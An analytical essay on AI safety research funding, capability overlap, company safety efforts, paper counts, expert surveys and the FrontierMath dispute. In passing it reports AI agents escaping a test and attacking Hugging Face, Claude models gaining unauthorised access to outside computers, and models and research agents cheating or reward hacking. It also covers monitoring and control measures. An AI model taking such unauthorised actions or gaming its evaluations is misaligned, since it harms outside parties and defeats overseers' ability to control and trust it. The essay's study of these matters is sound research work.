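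OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounds because it covered 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, not 20% of what it would use later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it would have owed alignment 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If it was using 400 units a year by the end of that period, it could have kept its promise while giving alignment only 1.25% of that year's computing power. OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem of alignment rather than to the team, and said it expected many teams to contribute.

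Even so, OpenAI never gave the team the promised computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune (2024). By then the company had disbanded the team, less than a year after the announcement, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*, which cited TechCrunch. OpenAI could in theory have used the 20% for alignment elsewhere in the company, but it hadn't said how anyone would count it. A company can meet a promise of this kind by relabelling other work as alignment unless it defines alignment work and publishes the total computing power used for it.

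The team's research plan is also relevant to capability overlap because its goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which OpenAI would then run in large numbers. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike gave mid-2027 as the deadline for solving the problem.

### Engineers and training runs in 2026

The clearest staffing figure comes from Anthropic, which disclosed in its August 2026 post on alignment and security that it had temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort began in early April, months before Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computers during tests. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

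This reassignment probably slowed capabilities progress, because researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic said its exposure was growing faster than its defences, since its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and its staff were using many more autonomous agents. Ren and colleagues would want a safety team to choose a problem like this, which grows with capability. But a funder wouldn't consider the work neglected, because companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their models and their customers' data. Anthropic gave no total, so the share of the company that moved can't be calculated from its figure.

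Another effort that spring combined safety and capability more closely. Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, so it froze changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, some because models could cheat in them and others because the tasks were broken. Repairing a broken task removes an incentive to cheat and probably makes training more efficient too. Few people would object to the repair for making training more efficient, and a company that cared only about performance would also want it done.

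Anthropic has since written that alignment and security must "mature faster than capabilities advance". This is differential progress in Bostrom's sense. It is also a stricter requirement than OpenAI's rising ratio, if both kinds of progress can be measured on the same scale.

OpenAI changed its operations after finding in July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that new monitoring tools alert OpenAI's safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and automatically pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the company's experiments on Astra, its strongest class of models, tested the new safeguards.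 OpenAI published figures for computing power but not for staff.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra further because of its possible hacking ability. Over the next week, the processors allocated to Astra in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of Astra's loss. If Astra had been using 100 processors, it would have lost about 59 and the other models would have gained about 50. For 50 to be a 17.2% increase, the other models must have started with about 290, so the total fell by only about 2%.

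OpenAI itself concluded that computing power blocked from one use will go to another. A company can therefore report a large cut in risky work without slowing its research as a whole. Moving computing power to other models may still lower risk, because those models are less dangerous. But anyone who wants a pause to buy time for safety research should ask whether the company's research slowed overall and how much of the freed computing power went to safety.

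### Automated alignment research

An AI system that does research is the hardest case for any rule about capability overlap, because it can work on either capabilities or safety. In 2023, OpenAI set out to build an automated alignment researcher. It now aims to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Alignment was the purpose of the 2023 project but is only one use of the planned system, which OpenAI says "can also be" a safety researcher.

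Pachocki defends the plan with a stronger form of the argument for frontier models. He says OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He doesn't think greatly accelerating the field is the right choice for researchers collectively, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. The objection to the original argument applies with more force here, because if staying at the frontier justifies automating capability research, it is hard to think of capability work it wouldn't justify.

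OpenAI says it has already reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under direction. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Yet people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI sorted the agents' work into stages such as coding and running experiments, but it didn't separate safety work from capability work, which would be the most useful breakdown for judging its claim that automation will help alignment.

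The best evidence that agents can do some alignment research comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, invented claims and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the result with the others. The agents couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions.

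The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model goes from 60% to 90%, it has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests for each problem using a geometric mean, which scores uneven results lower than an ordinary average does. A method that closes 75% of the gap on one test and 12% on another scores 30%, compared with an ordinary average of about 44%. If a method makes no improvement on one of the tests, its combined score is zero.

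The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. The best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results complicate Anthropic's older case for in-house frontier research, because the models under study were small and public. A frontier model did the research, but outsiders can rent one, and Chen and colleagues put the cost at about $4 an hour per agent.

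To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for the people's proposals. The comparison was uneven, however, because the people got one attempt each and no feedback, while the agents' result was the best of about 150. When Anthropic compared the best with the best on deception, it put Claude's advantage at only 20%. Chen and colleagues don't regard the study as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents find promising methods for people to refine.

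Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but they set no limit on how much a method could improve these capabilities. A method could therefore pass their checks and still fail Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter standard. Half an hour of training on a small model is unlikely to produce a dangerous advance. The research system, which Anthropic has released publicly, is a bigger concern because someone could replace its safety tests with coding tests and leave most of the rest unchanged. The release may not matter much, since capability researchers at large companies already have agents of their own.

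In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same automated audit that produced the final score, which probably makes its method look better than it is. The two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, so the result provides little evidence about aligning a much stronger successor.

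In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute explain why success on such problems may not carry over. Capability researchers can usually measure the result they want, so they train a model, test it and adjust. Alignment researchers can't safely release a powerful model to find out whether it is misaligned. They have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how informative these are, which people often do badly. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the errors that reviewers miss, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

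The evidence is also hard to combine. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three will miss it only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if the same blind spot causes every error. Agents that share training data and weights are more likely to share blind spots than a varied group of people, so a large body of automated research could inspire much more confidence than it deserves.

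Chen and colleagues avoided the first difficulty by choosing failures that already had tests. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. But they accept that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Uneven gains from automation would matter even if both alignment and capability research sped up. If agents tripled the pace of capability research but only doubled the pace of alignment research, the ratio of alignment progress to capability progress, which OpenAI wanted to increase, would fall by a third. To restore it, a company would have to increase alignment's computing power by half, assuming that progress rises in proportion to computing power. Automated research is therefore likely to favour capabilities unless managers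 allocate it otherwise, and neither company has published a rule for doing so.

### What the companies ask of outsiders

OpenAI says it funds outside research on subjects ranging from public input into AI design to uses of AI in cybersecurity. It gave comparative advantage as its reason for supporting the Alignment Project. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also uses comparative advantage to choose its own projects, while urging researchers in universities and other companies to adopt its pragmatic approach. Neither OpenAI nor the team mentions capability overlap as a reason for choosing a subject.

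Anthropic's recent requests to outside testers are more about how they run tests than what they test. It asks organisations that test unreleased models with weakened safeguards to cut off internet access by default, monitor each run and state what the model is allowed to attack. It also asks them to confirm that every task can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted area.

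Chen and colleagues come closer to offering a research agenda. They want a way to predict rare or new failures before anyone has written a test for them, better estimates of very unlikely dangers, and stronger methods for catching agents that cheat. These all address gaps in safety measurement and would do little for an ordinary product. They also propose training a model to forecast whether an experiment will succeed, so that alignment researchers can avoid expensive failures, but a capability team would want that model at least as much.

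## What grant records, paper counts and expert surveys show

Essays and funding calls show what companies and funders intend to support. Delaney, Guest and Williams counted papers by company safety teams to find out what those teams work on (*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024). They did this for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to help outside funders avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway.

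### Eighty company papers

Delaney and colleagues looked for safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept the 80 papers that could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They put each paper in the one category that fit it best and used a language model to check their choices.

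Since companies don't publish everything, the study also considers how each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, and make its products more useful. Product usefulness is the closest the study comes to measuring capability overlap.

| Category | Papers | Would the research make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Yes, a great deal |
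| Interpretability | 19 | Indirectly, but perhaps significantly |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes, by allowing higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Possibly, since testers learn how to get more out of models |
| Honest AI | 3 | Yes, by reducing false answers |
| Power-seeking | 3 | No, and it might make agents less useful |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods, such as systems with formal proofs) | 2 | Not in the near future |
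| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | No, except by allowing wider use |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Not much |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Yes, as agents deal with one another more |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | No, except by allowing wider use |

The first five categories contain 72 of the 80 papers, and Delaney and colleagues saw some way each category could improve products. Companies that followed their commercial interests would publish in roughly this pattern. But the judgments apply to whole categories, so they don't show that all 72 papers made models more capable. The largest category includes both RLHF, which companies use in their chatbots, and debate, which was still far from practical use. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that the company's history and values might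 explain this better than commercial incentives.

They expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may alarm the public, encourage regulation, or give a court evidence that it knew its products could be unsafe. When agents from several companies cause an accident together, it is hard to tell which company is to blame, so each has less reason to prevent it. They thought Anthropic might continue with model organisms, which its researchers had pioneered, and it has, for example by training a large model to cheat in a 2026 experiment.

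The count of zero for multi-agent safety partly reflects the search rules. Google DeepMind had already published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how agents cooperate, but the study left it out. An earlier version of the study also missed relevant papers because of faulty code, which Delaney and colleagues fixed in September 2024. A different search rule could easily double the count in a category with only one or two papers.

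### Companies compared with universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much larger sample and a broader definition of safety. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at the same three companies as well as at Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics. They divided credit for joint papers, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half a paper.

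By this count, 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' were about safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before release, while universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words associated with high-risk uses of AI and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of safety research. The next table divides the counts for four topics by each group's total output (1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers).

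| Topic | Company papers | Share of output | University papers | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Medical settings | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Persuasion, sycophancy, addiction and reward hacking | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

Relative to their output, companies published twice as much as universities on accuracy and about a third as much on misinformation. A more accurate model is both safer and more capable, so companies have two reasons to study accuracy, but few customers will pay more for a chatbot because it is harder for others to use for phishing. The paper counts are small, and a keyword search would miss a paper on flattery whose abstract doesn't contain the word "sycophancy".

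Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to commercial incentives. They also think company researchers' concern with existential risk draws attention away from systems already in use. Their counts can't separate the two causes. Strauss and colleagues also use "neglected" differently from Delaney and colleagues, who left out research on deployed systems from the start. A funder worried about medical errors and one worried about deceptive models could therefore each cite a count showing that companies neglect their subject.

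Newer counts cover the whole field and don't list companies separately. According to *Brainrot* (2026), safety papers at leading AI conferences rose from about 600 in 2022, or 9% of all papers there, to more than 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. Only ten of the 18,000 papers from 2025 concerned cognitive and mental health threats, such as addiction or the loss of skills.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to be an agent, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The 2020 percentages are shaky because they appear to be based on only 34 papers. The trend is still informative for funders because Ren and colleagues' results favoured work on defence against attackers, and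 many researchers have since moved towards it.

### What companies don't publish

Paper counts can mislead funders by missing work that companies don't publish. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, but companies already work on filters for chatbots' inputs and outputs. They have little reason to publish the details, which would help people get past the filters.

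Delaney and colleagues pointed out that a company may hold back research that makes models both safer and more capable, because competitors could use it. They thought robustness research was especially likely to stay secret for this reason. Counts of published papers would then understate the safety work that overlaps most with capability. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published research fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. The fall may have been deliberate, so the problem could be getting worse.

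### Awards under the calls

Few grant records are detailed enough to show whether funders followed their own criteria. Open Philanthropy lists no awards on the page for its 2025 technical safety call, and no breakdown by area appears to be public. A Good Ventures notice describes one award of $1.1 million to Redwood Research for collaborations with outside researchers on projects related to the call, but doesn't name a research area. Redwood specialises in control, so someone classifying grants might put the money under control evaluations, one of the starred areas, but the outside researchers may have worked on something else. Outsiders therefore can't check how much went to favoured subjects or how many proposals met the high bar for transparent architectures.

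The split between capability evaluations and other technical safety work is also hard to establish. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) report in *Expert Survey* that Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks. Comparing this with the $40 million planned for all 21 areas of the technical call doesn't give a ratio for the portfolio, because the first figure covers grants already made and the second covers planned spending in a different year.

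Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* entry reports that evaluations and benchmarking received 68% of the funder's recorded technical safety grants in 2024, or about $19 million of $28 million. This is weak evidence because the entry relies on a single source, which an AI model checked. The recorded grants are also a small part of the funding. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. If that total includes the $28 million, the share for evaluations could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the other $140 million went to them, to 95%, if all of it did.

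Incomplete records make the field hard to analyse. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, an independent tally of funders, has no figure for the total of AI safety grants that were never made public. Records can also go out of date quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, so an analysis that stopped in July would miss a large part of the year's spending.

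Large grants to organisations are hard to classify even when they are public. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others to a nonprofit that does both research and fieldbuilding. Counting the whole sum under one research area would add nearly three times as much to that area's total as the US National Science Foundation awarded in the first round of its safety programme.

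That first round is easier to check because the National Science Foundation published a short summary of each of the 11 projects. The call had excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly by improving their accuracy on standard tasks, and none of the summaries describes such a project. For example, a team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison planned to detect data unlike the training data, and a Princeton team planned a supervisor that watches a robot's actions and intervenes when necessary.

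The University of Virginia's stress tests for self-driving software come closer to what the rule excludes. The researchers would also fix the failures they found, which would make the software drive better. Even so, they would target rare failures, which barely affect an average accuracy score. The awards seem consistent with the rule, but the summaries are only a sentence or two long, and applicants who had read the exclusion had a reason to describe their projects as falling outside it.

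### What experts consider promising

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published papers in the relevant fields, to say which research they would support. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one subject. Of those who described their jobs, about half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for nonprofits.

The survey divided technical research into 105 areas. Respondents chose subjects they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale of 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers and multiplied them:

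promise = average importance × average tractability

The maximum is 25. They left out 29 areas that had too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
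| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 74 | Why very large networks don't overfit | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | How training algorithms favour some solutions | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of optimisation in neural networks | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

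The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If a fourth had given it 3, its average importance would have fallen to 4.5 and its promise to 19.13, tying it with hacking tests for fourth place. The result for monitoring agents is more reliable because nine people rated it and largely agreed. Respondents may also have favoured their own subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check this because the survey was anonymous.

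The surveyed experts' preference for practical tests over theory is clearer than their ranking of any one area. That preference is consistent with Open Philanthropy's decision to fund capability evaluations, but it conflicts with Schmidt Sciences' interest in theories of how models learn. The survey's two-year horizon disadvantages basic theory, so a funder willing to wait longer need not accept theory's low scores.

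The survey had no questions on neglectedness or capability externality. O'Brien and colleagues describe dangerous-capability tests as underfunded, but their direct evidence is that five of the 31 respondents who favoured such work named a lack of money for top researchers as the main obstacle. One respondent worried that capability advances the work would make possible might offset the safety benefits of predicting new abilities, and the promise score makes no deduction for this risk.

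A funder could adjust an area's promise score for neglectedness by multiplying it by the chance that nobody else would do the work. Weapons tests scored 20.2 for promise in the survey, and model organisms scored 15.7. Suppose the chance is 30% for weapons tests, which companies and governments already run, and 60% for model organisms. The adjusted scores are 6.1 and 9.4, which reverses the order. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how modest differences in neglectedness can outweigh the differences among the survey's leading areas.

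### Neglected areas and capability correlation

The next table shows Delaney and colleagues' counts alongside the correlations that Ren and colleagues found for chat models and the closest match in the survey. The matches are approximate because the categories differ from study to study.

| Area | Company papers | Correlation with capability | Survey rank of closest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | 62% to 79% (user and judge preferences) | 69th (training on AI feedback) |
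| Interpretability | 19 | Not measured | 13th (testing and applying methods) |
| Robustness | 10 | −28% to −43% (jailbreaks) | 51st (jailbreaks and planted instructions) |
| Honesty | 3 | −67% (sycophancy) | 3rd (tests for deception) |
| Power-seeking | 3 | −50% (conduct in text games) | No close match |
| Unlearning | 2 | −81% to −88% (weapons knowledge) | 62nd (limiting harmful abilities) |
| Safety by design | 2 | Not measured | 54th (formal verification) |
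| Model organisms | 1 | Not measured | 22nd |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Not measured | 7th (multi-agent tests) |
| Control | 0 | Not measured | 15th |

The evidence is most consistent for human feedback. Companies publish a lot about it, scores rise with capability, and the experts saw little promise in the version that uses AI feedback. Philanthropists have good reason to leave most of this work to companies, though debate, which Delaney and colleagues put in the same category, ranked 32nd.

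Sycophancy, power-seeking and dangerous knowledge are the best candidates for funding by both criteria, since companies had published few papers on them and more capable models did worse. However, the text-game scores for power-seeking hardly differed, and the correlation for dangerous knowledge is negative only because ignorance about weapons counts as safe. Sycophancy may be less neglected now that Anthropic's automated researchers have worked on it.

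Work on jailbreaks meets only one of the criteria, low correlation with capabilities, because more capable models didn't resist jailbreaks better. It doesn't appear neglected, since robustness was already the third-largest category and companies probably do more of this work than they publish.

Ren and colleagues report no capability correlations for control, multi-agent safety or model organisms, the three areas with the least research. In some cases a correlation would make little sense. A control method, for example, is a set of precautions around a model, so researchers score the precautions as well as the model. A funder who required evidence of low correlation would have to reject all three areas, although the experts ranked them in the top third. Funders have to judge these areas by an argument about how the danger changes as models improve.

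### Coding a sample of 50 grants

None of these studies or databases codes grants by capability externality. A reviewer could start by coding 50 technical safety grants drawn at random from one funder's public list. The grants should be at least two years old, so that other researchers have had time to use the results. The reviewer should code the funder's largest grants separately, because a random sample could easily miss a few grants that account for much of the money.

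For each grant, two people would read the resulting papers and, if the funder will share it, the proposal. They would answer four questions without seeing each other's answers.

| Question | Possible answers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the safety property improve with capability? | Yes, no, no clear trend, not measured | Scores across current models |
| Did the work make models generally more capable? | No gain found, gain in the project's own results, gain in later work by others, can't tell | Tests before and after, later papers that used the method |
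| Was the gain a purpose of the project? | Main purpose, by-product, no gain | Proposal and stated aims |
| Would a company have done the work? | Already had, probably, probably not, can't tell | Company papers, products and job advertisements |

The coders should keep "can't tell" separate from "no gain found". They should mark a project "can't tell" if its researchers never tested general ability, because counting it as harmless would make the portfolio look better than the evidence allows. They should divide a general support grant among the several projects it pays for only where the recipient's accounts show how it spent the money.

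For the University of Virginia project, for example, the first answer would be "not measured", because robustness to rare road conditions has no established correlation with capability. To answer the second question, the coders would compare the improved software with the original on ordinary roads and in the stress tests. If it drove better on both, they would record a gain, which the project's stated aims suggest would be a by-product. The last answer might well be "already had", because self-driving companies already test their software on rare events.

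The reviewer should report how often the coders agreed, after allowing for chance. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the coders agree on whether there was a capability gain for 40 of the 50 grants, or 80%, and each finds a gain in 30% of the 50. They would agree on 58% by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is only moderate. The coders would need to tighten their definitions before anyone relied on the results.

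A sample of 50 would give only a rough estimate. If the coders found a capability gain in 15 grants, or 30%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 43%. That is enough to distinguish a portfolio with few such grants from one where they are the majority, but not to detect a small change from one year to the next. Coefficient Giving could classify the grants more accurately than an outsider because it has the proposals and knows about the grants it hasn't made public.

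## Epoch AI: the FrontierMath contract and the founding of Mechanize

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies how fast AI is advancing, for example by testing models and tracking large data centres. Grants to Epoch would be hard to classify in a sample of AI safety grants, because most are for general support and its findings are useful both to people who build AI and to people who want to slow it down. In 2025, two disputes broke out over whether Epoch had used the money and labour of people worried about AI to help the companies building it.

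Epoch's largest donor is Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of donations of $70,000 or more, shows nine grants from Coefficient Giving totaling $47.8 million. That is about 96%, by value, of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount.

People who worried about AI risk had reason to fund Epoch's research and help with it, because they needed good data to judge how soon dangerous systems might arrive. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, has pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two well-known forecasts of very rapid progress, rely heavily on Epoch's work. Epoch had raised money and advertised jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers consider AI a serious danger. Some of the mathematicians who wrote test problems for Epoch probably thought they were helping to build a warning system.

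### The contract with OpenAI

FrontierMath is a test made up of very hard mathematics problems. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. The terms appear in Epoch AI's January 2025 statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

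OpenAI owns all 300 problems and had access to the solutions to all but 50. For those 50, which Epoch was still finalising, OpenAI was to receive only the problem statements. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement.

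Epoch asked for that permission before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024 but didn't get it in time, so the announcement didn't mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its o3 model and claimed a score of about 25% on the benchmark. A few hours earlier, with OpenAI's permission, Epoch had added a sentence to its paper thanking the company for its support. The sentence didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions.

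The following month, a contractor for Epoch complained in a forum post that many people who had worked on the benchmark had not known about OpenAI's role. They had signed nondisclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or work on them in shared online documents. The contractor believed most of them had taken this to mean the questions and answers would stay private. The contractor also argued that Epoch should have named its funder, and that people deciding whether to write problems should have known that a company might use their work to improve its models.

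Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said the contract had kept Epoch from revealing who was paying and how much of the data OpenAI could see. But Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and it later acknowledged that the agreement had never stopped it from telling the rest.

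### Whether o3's score was fair

Epoch conceded the complaint about late disclosure. A separate complaint was that OpenAI might have had an unfair advantage on its own benchmark. Besiroglu replied that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems. One contributor found this unconvincing, because nobody outside OpenAI could check and because developers sometimes train on test questions without noticing.

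A forum user called bruce collected the main statements in the dispute, including a denial from Nat McAleese of OpenAI, who said the company downloaded FrontierMath long after it froze o3's training data and looked at the results only after choosing which version of the model to announce. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, which weren't ready.

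A held-out set of 50 problems can reveal serious cheating but not a small advantage. If a model scores 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between that score and its score on the other 50. A held-out score of 15% would therefore be inconclusive, while a score of 5% would be strong evidence of an unfair advantage. OpenAI was also going to have the statements of the held-out problems, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them.

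The score was easy to misread even if it was accurate. According to Glazer, only some of the problems were at the frontier of mathematics, and others were closer to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A model could score 25% mostly by solving the easier ones.

None of this addresses the contractor's worry that contributors had unknowingly helped OpenAI to advance its models. OpenAI would gain more from the benchmark by keeping its promise not to train on the answers, because it would then have a reliable measure of mathematical ability to use in building better models. Training on the answers would inflate the score, and OpenAI would learn little about its models.

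### How FrontierMath could affect progress

A benchmark can help a developer without entering the training data. Developers try many versions of a model, varying the data or training methods, and keep those that do best on a validation set, a group of questions reserved for such comparisons. One critic of the contract thought OpenAI would gain most by testing small experimental models this way. Because OpenAI had the problems, it could run such tests as often as it liked, whereas it could have asked only for occasional scores if Epoch had kept the problems to itself.

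The problems may have been too hard at first for FrontierMath to work well as a validation set. Suppose a small model solves 2% of 250 problems, or 5, and a new training method lets it solve a fifth more. It then solves 6, and the developer can't tell whether the extra solution was luck. The same improvement would take a model from 100 solved problems to 120, which is much easier to detect, especially if the developer repeats the test. FrontierMath would therefore have been a poor validation set for weak models, a better one as models improved, and a poor one again when they could solve nearly everything.

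As with other hard benchmarks, developers could also use FrontierMath as a target, and everyone else could use it as a warning about AI progress. Neither use requires OpenAI to own the problems. The table lists the possible effects and the evidence for each.

| Possible effect | Does OpenAI need to hold the problems? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers aim for a higher score | No | OpenAI commissioned harder problems after the first 300 |
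| OpenAI uses the problems to compare experimental models | Yes | McAleese denied that the data guided o1 or o3, and his denial did not cover later models |
| A high score brings in customers, staff or investors | No | OpenAI publicised o3's score, but its effect on investment is unknown |
| People get early warning of a new ability | No | Scores recorded a very fast rise, but it is hard to name a precaution that anyone took because of them |
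| The public gets independent measurements | No, and OpenAI's ownership makes them less convincing | Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results |

McAleese's denial is plausible for o3 because, by one commenter's account, work on the benchmark began in about September 2024, only three months before OpenAI announced the model. This reasoning doesn't apply to later models, since OpenAI had the problems throughout their development.

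Some people doubted that the benchmark could matter much to a company that already had plenty of hard problems to train on. The critic answered that good, difficult tests are much scarcer than training questions, and McAleese himself called hard, uncontaminated benchmarks incredibly valuable. OpenAI's decision to buy more problems supports this view. But a company that values such tests enough to pay for them twice would probably have bought similar ones elsewhere if Epoch had refused. In that case, Epoch contributed to capabilities only to the extent that its test was better than another supplier's or available sooner.

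One defender of FrontierMath accepted that it might bring powerful AI sooner, but guessed that the benefit of informing the world was larger. He also thought that how quickly AI improves after reaching roughly human level matters more than when it gets there, and he couldn't tell which way the benchmark would affect that speed. The critic agreed about the speed but still thought the benefit didn't justify the lost time. He added that Epoch avoided the subject of risk in its public statements, so people who saw the scores wouldn't learn what to worry about.

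This last objection matters more than the contract for anyone deciding whether to fund a hard benchmark, because a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. A funder could make action more likely by agreeing beforehand with a government or company on how that body would respond if models reached a given score. FrontierMath is a poor candidate for such an agreement because a model that proves theorems isn't obviously dangerous, unlike one that can carry out a cyberattack.

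Earlier disclosure might not have changed the effect on capabilities much either. Some mathematicians would have declined to work for OpenAI, and Epoch could probably have replaced them, though perhaps at higher pay, since people often accept less from a nonprofit. Disclosure would mainly have benefited the contributors, who could have decided whether to take part knowing that OpenAI was involved.

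### Scores from 2025 to 2026

The harder set that OpenAI commissioned became Tier 4, the top level of the benchmark. It had 50 problems when Epoch launched it in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of them, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

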